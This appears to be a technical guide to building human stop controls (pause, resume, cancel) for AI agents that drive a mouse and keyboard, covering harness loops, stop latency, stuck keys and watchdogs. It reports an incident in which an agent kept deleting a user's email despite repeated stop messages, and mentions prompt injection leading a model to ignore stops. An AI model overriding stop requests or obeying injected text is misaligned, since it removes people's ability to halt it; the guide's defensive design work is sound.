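# Designing a human stop control for AI agents that use the mouse and keyboard: pause, resume and cancel

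## How an agent operates a screen, and where a stop can catch it

A computer-use agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that receives screenshots and responds with clicks, drags and keystrokes. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer models that can do this, and developers use them to fill in forms, test websites and gather information from web pages.

A stop control lets the person at the computer interrupt the agent. A pause stops the agent but keeps the task, and a resume continues it when the person asks. A cancel ends the task permanently, though it does not by itself undo anything. In a takeover, the person uses the mouse and keyboard in the agent's workspace while the agent is paused. OpenAI publishes a small demo of most of these controls, in which an agent fills in a fictional booking and the person can watch, take control, return control or stop.

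Interrupting a computer-use agent can leave the left mouse button held down partway through dragging a file, which is usually a bigger problem than the unfinished sentence left by interrupting a chatbot.

### The agent loop

The model has no direct connection to the computer. As Anthropic's *Computer use tool* explains, a program stands in between, receives the model's requests and turns them into real input. That program is the harness. One round goes like this:

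1. The harness sends the model the task and a screenshot.
2. The model replies with one or more actions, for example a left click at a given pixel.
3. The harness carries out the actions. The part of it that sends mouse and keyboard events to the operating system or browser is the input layer.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and sends it to the model, which replies again.

The rounds go on until a reply asks for no more actions. Google describes the same four steps for its Gemini models.

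The harness has to carry out a stop, because it presses and releases the keys, not the model. A message telling the model to stop has no effect until the harness next sends the model a request, and by then the harness may have run several more actions. Anthropic's sample loop ends after ten rounds unless the developer sets another limit, Google's after five, and OpenAI's after twenty. Someone who wants to stop the agent sooner needs a separate control, and OpenAI tells developers to add cancellation to its sample themselves.

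### One action, several events

When a model outputs a click, the operating system receives two events, a press and a release. Debian's manual page for *xdotool*, a command-line program that simulates input on Linux desktops, gives the gap between them as 12 milliseconds. The program also has separate commands for pressing and releasing: `mousedown` and `mouseup` for buttons, `keydown` and `keyup` for keys. It types text as a series of keystrokes, 12 milliseconds apart by default.

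A drag takes longer than a click because it has several steps. In sample code from OpenAI, the harness moves the pointer to the start of the path, presses the button, moves the pointer through the remaining points one by one, and then releases the button. The release code runs even if a move fails. Each step runs xdotool as a new process, so the process that pressed the button has already exited when the next one moves the pointer. The drag still works because the display system treats the button as down until it receives a release. If the harness itself crashes between the press and the release, the button stays down.

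Windows behaves similarly. Programs inject input with SendInput, which, according to Microsoft, "does not reset the keyboard's current state", so keys already down can interfere with later input. If an agent stops while holding Ctrl down, the person may well close a browser tab by typing W. Microsoft's *SendKeys.cs*, the source code of a component that types text into other programs, tracks whether it has changed Caps Lock or Num Lock. The stated reason is that SendInput alters the keyboard's global state.

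Windows has a function that blocks input, but calling it when the person presses stop does not work here. Microsoft's *Keyboard Input Overview* notes that SendInput goes on changing the system's table of pressed keys while the block is in force. Posting fake key messages straight to a window instead of using SendInput does not work either. Those messages leave the key state unchanged, so a program that checks whether Shift is down gets the state of the real keyboard and misses the simulated one. Microsoft (2005) calls the method unreliable, partly for this reason.

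There is also a small delay between sending an input event and its arrival. Microsoft's *When something gets added to a queue, it takes time* (2014) describes a customer who simulated a press of the A key, immediately checked whether A was down, and sometimes found that it wasn't, because the press was still in the queue. One or two events may therefore still arrive after a harness stops sending them.

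### What the model can ask for

How long a key or button can stay down depends partly on the actions available to the model. Anthropic's August 2026 toolset has 17 actions, and OpenAI's computer tool has nine.

| Purpose | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Look at the screen | `screenshot`, `zoom`, `cursor_position` | `screenshot` |
| Click | `left_click`, `right_click`, `middle_click`, `double_click`, `triple_click` | `click`, `double_click` |
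| Move and scroll | `mouse_move`, `scroll` | `move`, `scroll` |
| Drag, start to finish | `left_click_drag` | `drag` |
| Press or release the button alone | `left_mouse_down`, `left_mouse_up` | none |
| Use the keyboard | `type`, `key`, `hold_key` | `type`, `keypress` |
| Wait | `wait` | `wait` |

Most of these actions release whatever they press. `left_click_drag` presses at one point, drags to another and releases. For a Shift+click, the model names Shift inside the click action, and the harness holds the key only for that click. OpenAI's tool works the same way, and OpenAI's *Computer use* advises developers to put the modifier key in the click action instead of splitting the interaction into separate keyboard and mouse steps.

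`left_mouse_down` and `left_mouse_up` each perform only half of a click or drag. Anthropic provides them for drags that `left_click_drag` can't express, and recommends them for selecting cells in spreadsheets. Suppose the model has to drag a file onto a folder, hold it there until the folder springs open, and then pick a place inside. It may press the button in one reply, look at a screenshot, move the pointer in the next reply and release the button in a third. The button stays down throughout, even while the model is generating text and the harness is idle, so a stop control can't assume that an idle harness means nothing is held down.

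On desktops and in browsers, Google's Gemini 3 models have `key_down` and `key_up` as well as `mouse_down` and `mouse_up`, so they can hold any key down from one reply to the next. With Anthropic's toolset, only the left mouse button can stay down between replies, although `hold_key` can hold a key down for up to 300 seconds within a single action. None of OpenAI's nine actions should leave a key or button down when it ends, so one that is still down indicates a fault in the harness. This makes OpenAI's tool the easiest of the three to stop cleanly, but its model cannot look at the screen in the middle of a drag.

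### Batches

A model can return a batch of actions in one reply, to be run in order. OpenAI's older preview tool returned one action per call, and OpenAI lists batches among the changes in its successor. Batching is faster because there are fewer replies to wait for. If each reply takes three seconds, returning a click, some typing and a screenshot separately means nine seconds of waiting, while returning them in one batch means three.

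Later actions in a batch usually depend on earlier ones. For example, typed text goes wherever the previous click put the cursor. Anthropic therefore tells developers to run the actions strictly in order, skip the rest if one fails, and report every action to the model, including the skipped ones. A harness that follows these rules already has a way to abandon a batch partway through, and a person's stop request can use the same mechanism.

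A harness that checks for a stop request only when a new reply arrives will run the whole batch of actions before it stops. Anthropic's guidance on asking the user's permission says to check before each action, because a batch can complete a multistep operation within one turn, and OpenAI's says to halt before the first action that needs confirmation. The check for a stop request can go in the same place. Developers whose harness can't do this can set an option in Anthropic's interface that limits the model to one action per reply, though every action then requires its own model call.

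Checking for a stop between actions doesn't help much when the model writes code. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends replacing structured actions with short scripts that the model writes and the harness runs, controlling the mouse and keyboard through a software library. One script can contain dozens of clicks in a loop, but the harness runs it as a single call, so the check has to go inside the functions the script uses to click and type. The sample code waits 30 seconds for a response, but OpenAI notes that this timeout only limits how long the client waits, and the script may keep clicking after it expires.

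### One round, with five places for a stop

An agent might need to send a colleague a signed report through a chat program, which is open beside a file manager. Dropping a file on the chat window opens a caption box, and pressing Return sends the file and caption together. The model returns a batch of four actions: clicking to bring the file manager to the front, dragging the file onto the chat window, typing the caption with a Return at the end, and taking a screenshot.

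The times below are made up, with two exceptions. The 12-millisecond gaps are xdotool's defaults, and the half-second waits between actions match a pause in Anthropic's sample code that lets the screen update.

| Time | What happens | A stop just afterwards lands |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000 s | The harness sends a screenshot and the model starts its reply | during generation |
| 3.000 s | The reply is complete | before the batch |
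| 3.050 s | Click: button down | between the events of one action |
| 3.062 s | Click: button up | between actions |
| 3.562 s | Drag: button down on the file | between the events of one action |
| 4.162 s | Drag: button up over the chat window | between actions |
| 4.662 s | Type: first key of "Here is the signed report." | between the events of one action |
| 4.974 s | Type: Return | after a commit point |
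| 5.474 s | Screenshot, and the next round starts | during generation |

At 1.5 seconds the model is still generating its reply and nothing is moving on the screen. All or part of that reply may arrive after the person presses stop, and the harness has to discard it. OpenAI's instruction for incomplete replies is "Do not execute a partially generated action." A stop at this point also leaves the mouse button held down if the agent pressed it with `left_mouse_down` in an earlier round and has not released it.

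Most stops will also land during generation, because it takes up more than half of the round. The mouse button is down for only 0.6 of the round's 5.5 seconds, about 11 percent. A developer who tests the stop five times at random moments will, more often than not, never test it while the mouse button is down, and will conclude that it works.

At 3.02 seconds the harness has received four actions but run none of them, so the computer is unchanged. The model's requests are still unanswered, which matters once the task resumes. OpenAI's interface marks such a call "completed", meaning that the model has finished writing it. A harness that treated this label as proof that the action had run would wrongly show the report as sent. The gap before the actions run lasts 50 milliseconds in this example, but if the harness requires approval before it runs anything, the gap lasts as long as the person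 takes to decide.

A safe point is a moment between actions when the agent can stop without leaving an action half done. At 4.4 seconds, for example, the file is attached, the caption box is open and empty, and the agent is not holding down a key or mouse button. The job is half done, but every action in it is either finished or not begun, and the person could type a caption or close the box. However, the harness's latest screenshot is from before the click, so the model has not yet received an image of the attached file.

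A stop at 3.8 seconds interrupts the drag while the mouse button is down and the file is between the two windows. If the harness stops without sending the release, the file follows the pointer when the person moves the mouse, and whoever next releases the button drops the file on whatever is underneath. A double-click interrupted halfway leaves a single click, which may select what the agent meant to open. An interrupted key combination can leave Ctrl or Alt held down. Stopping the typing at 4.8 seconds is harmless, since it leaves about half a caption and probably no key held down.

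By 5.1 seconds the agent has pressed Return and the colleague has the report. Return was the commit point, after which the harness can no longer withdraw what it has done. Some chat programs will delete a sent message, but the colleague may have read it by then. A stop at 4.97 seconds would have left the finished caption in its box, and the person could have cleared it with a keystroke. The caption took less than a third of a second to type, so a person who decided to stop on seeing the first words would almost certainly have been too late. The harness also has no picture of the sent message yet, because the stop arrived before the screenshot at the end of the batch.

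## Getting the stop request to the input layer in time

A stop can only prevent input that the harness has not yet sent. Stop latency is the time from the person's request to the last input event the agent sends. It depends on how often the harness checks for a request and on whether the person makes it by typing a message to the agent, clicking a stop button, pressing a key that works in every program, or moving the physical mouse.

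### Chat messages

On 23 February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, posted that an agent had deleted her inbox while she was telling it to stop. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps. Willison (2026) reproduces the post and describes her screenshot in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 pm, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept deleting. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. In a second screenshot, in International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she tells the agent that it stopped only when she killed every process on the machine.

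Goldman's *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Fortune, 2026) reports the same events, but all of these accounts seem to rest on Yue's own posts. It is unclear how many emails the agent deleted. Goldman reports that it deleted the entire inbox, while the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), a database entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

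Yue had told the agent to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, but by her account it lost that instruction when it condensed a conversation that had grown too long. Separately, her later requests to stop were chat messages, which OpenClaw apparently passed to the model as ordinary text. Beta version 2026.2.24 added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that abort a task (OpenClaw, 2026), which suggests that neither had worked before. The current list, in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, includes all three of her messages. The agent was deleting mail with terminal commands rather than the mouse, but a chat message takes the same route either way.

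That route is slow. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, an ordinary message does not interrupt a running action, and the model reads it only before its next reply. If the model has requested several actions in parallel, all of them run first. Nous Research's *Slash Commands Reference* describes a similar command for another agent, Hermes, in which a note sent during a task arrives after the next tool call. In the coding section of Anthropic's desktop app, a typed correction also waits for the current action to finish, but a stop button interrupts immediately.

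A stop message sent to the model works only if the model obeys it, even when it arrives in time. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in web pages or images over the user's instructions, so a malicious page could conceivably cause the model to ignore a stop message. The stop request should therefore set a flag in the input layer, which checks it before sending any mouse or keyboard input. The flag should stay set until the person resumes the task. The harness can tell the model about the stop afterwards.

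Engineers who control motors have the same problem. The library described in tl-elliptec's *The stop() command* sends its stop command ahead of all others, because a stop that waited in the queue would arrive after the movement was over.

Chat is still worth supporting because a person away from the computer may have no other way to stop the agent. The program that receives the messages has to recognise a stop request before it reaches the model. OpenClaw matches only complete messages, so "stop openclaw" aborts the task but "stop deleting my email" goes to the model. Looser matching would also abort the task on "stop at the first result that fits". A stop button in the chat window avoids the need to interpret messages.

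### On-screen buttons

A stop button works well when the agent has its own virtual machine and the person watches from outside with a separate pointer. On a shared desktop, the person has to reach the button with the same pointer the agent is using. The documentation for PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard, warns that it is hard to close a program with the mouse while the cursor is moving on its own.

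An on-screen stop button is even less reliable while the agent is holding down a mouse button or key. If the agent is holding the left mouse button, the person's press may not register as a new click, and if it is holding Ctrl, the person's click becomes a Ctrl+click. The agent might also click the stop button by mistake. A shared desktop therefore needs at least one way to stop the agent without using the pointer.

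### A system-wide key

When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, takes control of a Mac's desktop, a notification reads "Claude is using your computer · press Esc to stop," according to Anthropic's *Let Claude use your computer from the CLI*. Pressing Escape in any program, or Ctrl+C in the terminal window, aborts the current action. Claude Code then releases its lock on the machine, brings back the apps it had hidden and returns control to the person. Anthropic describes the abort as immediate but doesn't say how long it takes.

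Claude Code also consumes the key press, so the application on the screen never receives it. Anthropic's stated reason is that this keeps prompt injection, in which text on the screen carries instructions for the model, from using the key to dismiss dialogs. Escape also closes dialogs and menus in most programs. If the application did receive the key press, someone who stopped the agent while the signed report was waiting in its caption box might also close the box and lose the attachment. The harness should consume the key's release too, because some programs act on the release.

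Agents also press Escape, for example to close a menu, so the harness must distinguish the agent's Escape from the person's. On Windows it can use a low-level keyboard hook, a function that Windows calls for every keystroke. Microsoft's *Why aren’t low-level hooks injected?* (2005) explains that Windows calls the hook before deciding which window will receive the key, which is why the hook can consume it. The hook also receives flags with each keystroke, and one of them, LLKHF_INJECTED in Microsoft's *KBDLLHOOKSTRUCT structure (winuser.h)*, marks keys that came from software. The simplest rule is to stop the agent on an Escape without this flag and let Escapes with the flag through.

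Under that rule, Escape may not work for people who rely on dictation programs, on-screen keyboards or remote-control tools, which can also send keys through software. LibreAutomate, an automation library for Windows, has one property for keys sent by any program and another for keys it sent itself. A harness can make the same distinction by attaching its own number to every event it sends. The hook receives that number in the dwExtraInfo field and can treat any Escape without it as a stop request. Other programs could then stop the agent by accident, but that is usually less harmful than a stop key that doesn't work.

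The hook should also react to Escape in combination with other keys. If the agent is holding Shift, the person's Escape arrives as Shift+Escape, and a shortcut defined as Escape alone may not fire.

A hook can also fail silently. Windows gives it a limited time to respond, at most one second in current versions, and may remove it if it takes longer. Microsoft's *LowLevelKeyboardProc callback function* notes that the program has no way to detect the removal. This is likely to happen when a developer installs the hook on the thread that runs the agent loop, because that thread may spend three seconds waiting for the model's reply. The stop key would then work in a quick test but have stopped working an hour later.

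Microsoft advises running the hook on a dedicated thread that passes the work to another thread and returns immediately. For most purposes, it recommends raw input instead, an interface that monitors the keyboard without delaying other programs. Raw input can't stop a keypress from reaching the application, so it doesn't replace the hook here, but it is a good backup for detecting keypresses in case Windows removes the hook.

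### Moving the mouse

Each time a program calls a PyAutoGUI function, the library's fail-safe checks whether the pointer is in a corner of the primary monitor and, if it is, raises a `FailSafeException`. PyAutoGUI also waits a tenth of a second after each call, which gives the person time to slam the mouse into a corner.

This takes little code and no special permissions, and people can do it in a panic. However, the check happens only when the program calls the library. While the model is generating a reply, there may be no calls for several seconds, and if the pointer leaves the corner before the next one, the request is lost. The library also checks only where the pointer is, so if the agent moves it to a corner, the agent's next action sets off the fail-safe.

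Combining PyAutoGUI with Anthropic's sample code causes a more serious problem. The sample code catches every error an action raises and reports it to the model as a failed action. The fail-safe would end the current batch, but the model would respond to the error with a new plan and carry on as soon as the mouse left the corner. The harness has to catch `FailSafeException` separately and set the stop flag.

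Alternatively, the harness can treat any movement of the real mouse as a stop request. It can tell the person's movements from the agent's because Windows marks mouse events from software, just as it marks keystrokes. The flag is LLMHF_INJECTED in the old Microsoft documentation hosted by techshelps. Mouse movement is probably the fastest trigger, since many people will grab the mouse before they remember any key. It is also the easiest to set off by accident, by bumping the desk or moving a cable. Requiring a minimum distance, perhaps 50 pixels within a fifth of a second, would filter out most bumps but delay detection. Until the harness reacts, the person's movement also shifts the pointer the agent is using, so the agent's next click may land in the wrong place.

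On a shared desktop, Escape should be the main stop control. People sometimes press it out of habit, but pressing it is at least a deliberate act. Mouse movement is a reasonable addition if it only pauses the task, since an accidental pause wastes a few seconds, while an accidental cancel may lose the whole task. If the agent has its own virtual machine, the person's mouse can't interfere with its work, so there is little reason for mouse movement to stop the agent.

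### How long a stop can take

Four delays add up to an upper bound:

stop latency ≤ detection time + time to the next check + time to the next safe point + release time

A stop begins with the person's reaction time, which no harness can shorten. Detection time then runs from the key press until the stop flag is set. After that, the harness has to reach its next check of the flag, finish anything it can't leave half done, and release whatever it is holding.

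The table shows how to calculate the bound for the earlier example of the signed report, with all times in milliseconds. The assumed times are 20 ms for detection, 10 ms for release, and 12 ms between neighbouring events within an action.

| The harness checks | Detection | Next check | Next safe point | Release | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| once per model step | 20 | 5,474 | 0 | 10 | 5,504 |
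| before each action | 20 | 1,100 | 0 | 10 | 1,130 |
| before each event | 20 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 54 |

In the first row, the harness checks for a stop request at the top of its loop, just before it asks the model for a reply. This is a bad place for the check, although it is the obvious one in Anthropic's sample code. Someone who presses Escape just after the model starts generating will have to wait for the reply to finish and then watch the agent click, drag, type and send the report. A second check when the reply arrives fixes that case, but it doesn't catch a stop requested while the batch is running.

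If the harness checks for a stop request before each action, the longest delay is the drag plus the half-second wait after it. The model's three seconds of generation no longer add to the delay, because the harness checks again before acting on the reply. Typing is still a problem because the harness types the caption and presses Return to send it as a single action, so pressing Escape after the first letter is too late to stop the caption from being sent. With 5,000 characters of text, the harness would type for a minute at xdotool's default speed before checking again.

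If the input layer checks for a stop request before each event, it stops typing the caption after a letter or two. The 12 milliseconds in the safe-point column is the time needed to release a mouse button in the middle of a click, and a double-click needs somewhat longer. Reading a flag takes almost no time, so the main difficulty for the developer is writing the input layer to allow these checks. A harness that hands a whole paragraph to xdotool in one command can't check between letters. It has to send the text a few characters at a time, or be ready to kill the xdotool process and clean up after it.

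### Long holds and waits

Checking for a stop request before every event is not enough during a 300-second `hold_key`, which has only two events, a press and a release. If the harness sleeps between them, the maximum delay before it notices a stop request rises from 54 milliseconds to 300 seconds. If the held key is Delete and the system repeats it, that is long enough to empty a document.

`wait` can also last 300 seconds. It sends no input, so technically it adds nothing to stop latency, but if a person presses stop during a wait, nothing appears to happen. They may reasonably conclude that the stop has failed and kill the harness, which could leave a key from an earlier action held down.

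Every wait should end early when the stop flag is set. In Python, `time.sleep(300)` becomes `stop_event.wait(timeout=300)`, where `stop_event` is a `threading.Event` shared with the thread that listens for Escape. The call returns as soon as that thread sets the event. The half-second pauses between actions and the wait for the model's reply must also be interruptible.

The motor library, tl-elliptec, lacks this last part. Its stop command skips the queue, but the library can't interrupt a move to a fixed position once the motor has begun it.

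### What the screen should show

The screen should change to "Stopping…" as soon as the harness detects the request, ideally within a tenth of a second. Otherwise, people press the key again or grab the mouse while the harness may still be holding a button down. "Stopped" should appear only after the harness has sent its last event and released any keys or buttons it was holding, because people will read it as a signal that they can take the mouse.

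If stopping takes more than about a second, the message should give the reason, such as "Stopping: finishing a drag". OpenClaw does something similar for messages that redirect a task. When it can't safely interrupt the running action, its interface shows "Steering…" and explains the wait when the person hovers over it. The person also needs a way to force the stop in case the harness hangs. Otherwise they may have to log out of the computer and lose any unsaved work, which is the last resort in Automate the Boring Stuff, a programming book by PyAutoGUI's author.

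The message should be visible whichever program is in front, and the harness should keep it out of the screenshots it sends to the model, as Claude Code does with its terminal window. People in a hurry tend to press Escape several times. The harness should consume the extra presses while it is stopping and for perhaps half a second afterwards, because otherwise one of them may close a dialog the user wanted to keep open.

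## Releasing the keys and mouse buttons the agent is holding

An agent selecting several files may hold Ctrl so that each click adds a file to the selection. If the person stops the agent between clicks and the harness sends no further input, Ctrl stays down. In many programs, the person's next scroll then zooms the view instead of moving it. A plain click on a file adds it to the agent's selection, and the person's next action applies to every selected file.

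Remote-desktop software has had this fault for years. *RStudio ctrl key sticking*, a thread on an Ohio Supercomputer Center forum, describes a remote session that kept Ctrl down after a user switched away with Ctrl+Tab. Just clicking on a word in RStudio, a statistics program, then opened a search of the documentation. Liniere (2026), a user of a remote-access program, estimates in the post *BUG* that Alt or Ctrl jams in about one session in ten. The post also mentions that the Windows On-Screen Keyboard lights up any key the system counts as down, which developers can use to find stuck keys.

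### The input record

To release the right keys, the harness needs an input record, a list of everything the agent is holding in the order in which it was pressed. Short pseudocode covers the whole procedure:

```
held = []                      # the input record, oldest press first
stopped = false

press(x):
    with lock:
        if stopped: refuse
        add x to the end of held
        send "x down"

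release(x):
    with lock:
        if x is in held:
            send "x up"
            remove x from held

stop():
    stopped = true
    with lock:
        while held is not empty:
            x = last item in held
            send "x up"
            remove x from held
```

The lock prevents a press from being added after the stop has emptied the record. `press` and `release` hold it for one event at a time, and `stop` holds it until the record is empty. If the harness kept the lock for a whole action, a stop during a 300-second `hold_key` would have to wait until the 300 seconds were up.

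Releasing keys and buttons in the reverse of the order they were pressed matters because programs often check the modifier keys when a mouse button is released. In Windows, dragging a file to another folder on the same disk moves it, but holding Ctrl while dragging copies it instead. A harness that released Ctrl before the mouse button could turn the agent's copy into a move.

The pseudocode adds a press to the record before sending it, and removes it only after sending the release. If the harness crashes between updating the record and sending the press or release, the record may list a key that is up, which is usually harmless. The opposite order could leave a key down with no record of it. If sending the press fails, the harness should remove the entry.

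On Windows, the harness can pass all the releases to SendInput in one call. Microsoft guarantees that the person's own input won't land between the events of a single call, so they can't type a letter when only some of the modifier keys have been released.

The harness should then check that the releases worked. Microsoft recommends GetAsyncKeyState, a function that reports whether a key is down. Its result can be out of date while an event is still in the queue, as Microsoft's example of the simulated A key showed, but waiting about 50 milliseconds before checking should usually be enough. If the key is still down, the harness can send the release again. If that also fails, it should tell the person which key to tap.

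A release can fail because Windows doesn't let a program send input to another program with higher privileges. If a program running as administrator comes to the front while the agent is holding Ctrl, Windows may block the release, and neither SendInput's return value nor its error code identifies this as the cause.

Some stuck keys also seem to need a delay before the release. In *Control modifier key gets stuck after keyboard shortcut execution (new implementation only)*, a thread about a Mac automation program, a user clears the key by waiting half a second and then releasing every modifier. A reply reports more than 100 failed attempts to reproduce the fault, so it may be specific to that user's setup.

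### WebDriver's version, for browsers

WebDriver, a W3C web standard that lets programs control a browser, mainly for testing websites, already includes a procedure of this kind. Under its 2018 text, each simulated press adds the matching release to an "input cancel list". The Release Actions command then sends the listed releases in reverse order and clears the browser's record of the simulated keyboard and mouse. In a 2016 discussion on a W3C mailing list, Uong understood the command as a way to clean up after a failed sequence of actions, which is close to what a stop control needs.

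WebDriver keeps a list of releases to send, and it never removes an entry when a key comes up normally. After a program has typed "abc", the list still contains three releases, but sending them does nothing because WebDriver ignores the release of a key that isn't down. A desktop harness can't leave old releases in its list this way, because sending an extra release for Shift would let go of it even if the person is holding it down.

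The 2018 text records a press before carrying it out, as the pseudocode does, but a later version records it afterwards. The reason can be seen in a Firefox bug report, where the developer whimboo describes a pen press that failed because Firefox didn't support pens. The release was already on the list, so the cleanup failed too. Recording the press first and removing the entry if the press fails avoids this problem and keeps the protection against crashes.

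ChromeDriver, the program that connects WebDriver to Chrome, gained the command in two steps. Chen (2018), in *[ChromeDriver] Add Release Actions endpoint* added it without the cancel list. Two months later, Chen (2019), in *[ChromeDriver] Implement Release Actions for keys* added the list for keyboard actions and fixed a failing test from the shared suite that browser makers use to check conformance. Judging by its name, the test holds down several character keys, calls Release Actions and checks that the key-up events arrive in reverse order. An example in *Input*, part of the documentation for the popular browser-testing library Selenium, presses A and then B, calls Release Actions and checks that the page receives B's release first. Neither test covers mouse buttons, or a release that arrives while another action is running.

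Mozilla's source code for Firefox puts a release command in the same queue as other actions, so if a stop control sends one during a ten-second drag, the release waits for the drag to finish. The harness should therefore send the drag as several short commands and check the stop flag between them. Splitting the drag works because the browser driver keeps a record of the held keys and the pointer position for the whole session, as Selenium's *Actions API* explains.

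The newer protocol, WebDriver BiDi, has an `input.releaseActions` command. According to MDN's *input.releaseActions command*, it releases the held keys and buttons for one browsing context, such as a tab, and resets that context's input state. Firefox has supported it since version 113 (whimboo, *Implement "input.releaseActions" command*). Safari's engine, WebKit, apparently still lacks it, because the request from Moura (2025), in *[WebDriver][BiDi] Implement the input.releaseActions method* was still open in July 2026.

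Both commands release only input simulated through the browser's own interface. If the harness pressed Ctrl with SendInput or xdotool, Release Actions doesn't release it, even when the browser is in the foreground. A harness that uses both methods also needs a record of the keys and buttons it holds through the desktop, and must run both cleanups when a person stops the agent.

### What a release can set off

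Programs respond when a key or mouse button is released as well as when it is pressed. Releasing a mouse button can complete a click or drop a file, so the stop control needs a separate procedure for an unfinished drag.

On Windows, pressing and releasing Alt without pressing another key moves the keyboard focus to the menu bar in many programs. The Windows key opens the Start menu in the same way. Suppose the person stops the agent after it has pressed Alt but before it presses F. If the harness just releases Alt, the person's next few letters may choose menu commands instead of going into their document.

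The usual workaround is to tap another key before releasing Alt or the Windows key, so that Windows doesn't register the key as pressed alone. AutoHotkey, a Windows automation program, taps Ctrl by default. The harness needs to do this only if the agent has pressed no other key since Alt or the Windows key went down, so the input record should include later keystrokes too. The tap is also new input after a stop, so the harness has to allow it from the release procedure while blocking all other new input. Pressing Escape after the release would close the menu, but if no menu had opened, it might close a dialog instead.

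Tapping Ctrl doesn't help if the agent is halfway through Alt+Tab, because releasing Alt switches to the highlighted window. Whether the agent should finish such a combination before stopping is a separate decision.

The release can also go to the wrong window, because keyboard events normally go to the program in front, which may have changed since the key was pressed. Developers of Blender, a 3D modelling program, traced one fault to the program's own record of the modifier keys. After the user switched windows, Blender still recorded Alt as down and treated left clicks as middle clicks until the user tapped Alt. An agent's stop could cause the same fault if the "Stopping…" message took the keyboard focus before the harness had released Alt, so the message should appear without taking focus.

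Browser cleanup has had side effects. Moura (2020), in *[WebDriver] Support input cancel list*, reports that WebKit sent the mouse release at the top-left corner of the page instead of at the pointer's last position. In a drag, that could drop the item in the wrong place. Klaar (2021), in *loss on focus after release-action*, found that Release Actions made an element in Safari lose focus, so a person who started typing straight after a stop might lose what they typed.

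### When the person is holding the same key

A person may be holding Shift when they press Escape to stop the agent. If the agent is holding Shift too, Windows keeps only one state for the key, so the harness's release marks it as up while the person is still pressing it. The person's next letter may then come out in lower case.

To avoid releasing keys that the person is physically holding, the harness keeps a second list of those keys and skips them when it releases the agent's. It can build this list because the keyboard hook that detects Escape also distinguishes real keystrokes from simulated ones. The skipped keys are released when the person lets go of them.

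The person can also release a key that the agent is holding. If the agent is holding Ctrl and the person taps Ctrl, the agent's next click is a plain click, which may clear a selection that took several minutes to build. The hook should remove Ctrl from the input record when this happens, and on a shared desktop it is probably best to pause the agent as well.

The hook can miss events, especially if Windows has removed it for responding too slowly. The harness might then skip a key that the person released long ago. It can handle most of these cases by repeating the check a second later and asking the person to tap any key that is still down.

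### Crashes and lost connections

If the harness crashes, it can't run its own stop procedure. The simplest protection is to put the release in a `finally` block, which Python and many other languages run even when an action fails. The *key up* documentation for agent-desktop, a desktop automation tool, recommends using one whenever a modifier key is held, and warns against holding Shift through a five-second wait. Another safeguard is to limit how long a hold can last. A desktop agent whose code appears on Glama, a directory of AI tools, releases held modifiers automatically after the next action.

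A `finally` block doesn't run if the operating system kills the process, as happens when a user ends it from Task Manager. Killing the process doesn't release the keys. Users of Barrier, a program for sharing one keyboard between computers, report on GitHub that modifier keys stayed stuck after they killed it. One had to log out and restart the graphical system.

A watchdog, a small separate process that can release the keys after the harness has died, covers this case. It works as follows:

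1. Before each press, the harness sends the entry to the watchdog and waits for confirmation.
2. After each release, the harness tells the watchdog to remove the entry.
3. The input layer also sends a regular signal, perhaps every half second, to show that it is still running.
4. If the connection closes or the signal stops for two seconds, the watchdog kills whatever remains of the harness.
5. It then releases the remaining inputs in reverse order.

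The watchdog has to kill the harness before releasing anything, because a harness that had only frozen might recover and press the keys again. The watchdog can also provide the forced stop that a person needs when the normal one hangs. This design requires an extra message before each press and another program to maintain. Because the watchdog can itself fail, the harness should also save the record to disk and check for leftover entries when it next starts.

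A watchdog helps more when the model can hold keys between replies. Google's can, so if the harness crashes during the several seconds the model takes to generate a reply, Ctrl can be left down. With OpenAI's tool, a key would stay down only if the harness crashed during an action. A `finally` block is worth having in either case, and a watchdog is worth adding for any agent that can hold keys between replies or shares a person's desktop.

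If the agent controls another computer over a network, the connection can drop after the press and before the release. The watchdog has to run on the computer that receives the input, because a program at the other end could no longer reach it. A short timeout frees the keys quickly, but a brief network fault can then end a drag early and drop the file wherever the pointer is. Two seconds seems a reasonable compromise, though the right value depends on the connection.

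Remote sessions can also lose a key release without disconnecting. In 2022 Nutanix, which then ran the browser-based desktop service Frame, found that Left Ctrl could stick after someone pressed Ctrl+V. Pressing Left Ctrl again freed it, according to Nutanix's *Keyboard Input Issue When Using Certain CTRL Hotkeys* (2022). Liniere's similar remedy, tapping the key on the local keyboard, often, but not always, worked. After a reconnection, the harness should release any keys still held down before it does anything else, and it shouldn't press them again when the task resumes.

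### Recorded inputs or every modifier

Some tools release every modifier key instead of recording which keys the agent is holding. After a crash, agent-desktop recommends doing this with separate commands for Shift, Command, Ctrl and Alt. The two methods fail in different situations.

| Situation | Release recorded inputs | Release every modifier |
|---|---|---|
| The agent holds Ctrl and the left mouse button | Frees both | Frees Ctrl but leaves the button down |
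| The agent holds Delete | Frees it | Leaves it down |
| Only the person holds Shift | Leaves it alone | Lets go of the person's Shift |
| The harness has lost its record | Frees nothing | Frees any stuck modifier |

On a shared desktop, the harness should first try to release only the keys and mouse buttons recorded as held by the agent. If that record is missing, it can reasonably release every modifier key instead, as long as it also releases the mouse buttons and skips any key the person is holding. If the agent has its own virtual machine, the harness can safely release both the recorded inputs and every modifier before a takeover, because nobody else is typing there yet.

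### Agents in background windows

Some agents work in windows behind the one the person is using. They send each event to a particular window or browser tab, so a key they hold down doesn't affect the person's typing. WebDriver works this way, with a simulated keyboard separate from the real one.

On Windows, a harness can post messages straight to a background window without affecting the person's input, but the program behind that window still reads the real modifier keys. If the agent posts a click while the person is holding Ctrl to copy text in the front window, the background program may treat it as a Ctrl+click. The harness can reduce this risk by posting clicks only when the person has released all modifiers. Microsoft notes that posted messages also work poorly with accented letters and with the input methods used for languages such as Chinese and Japanese.

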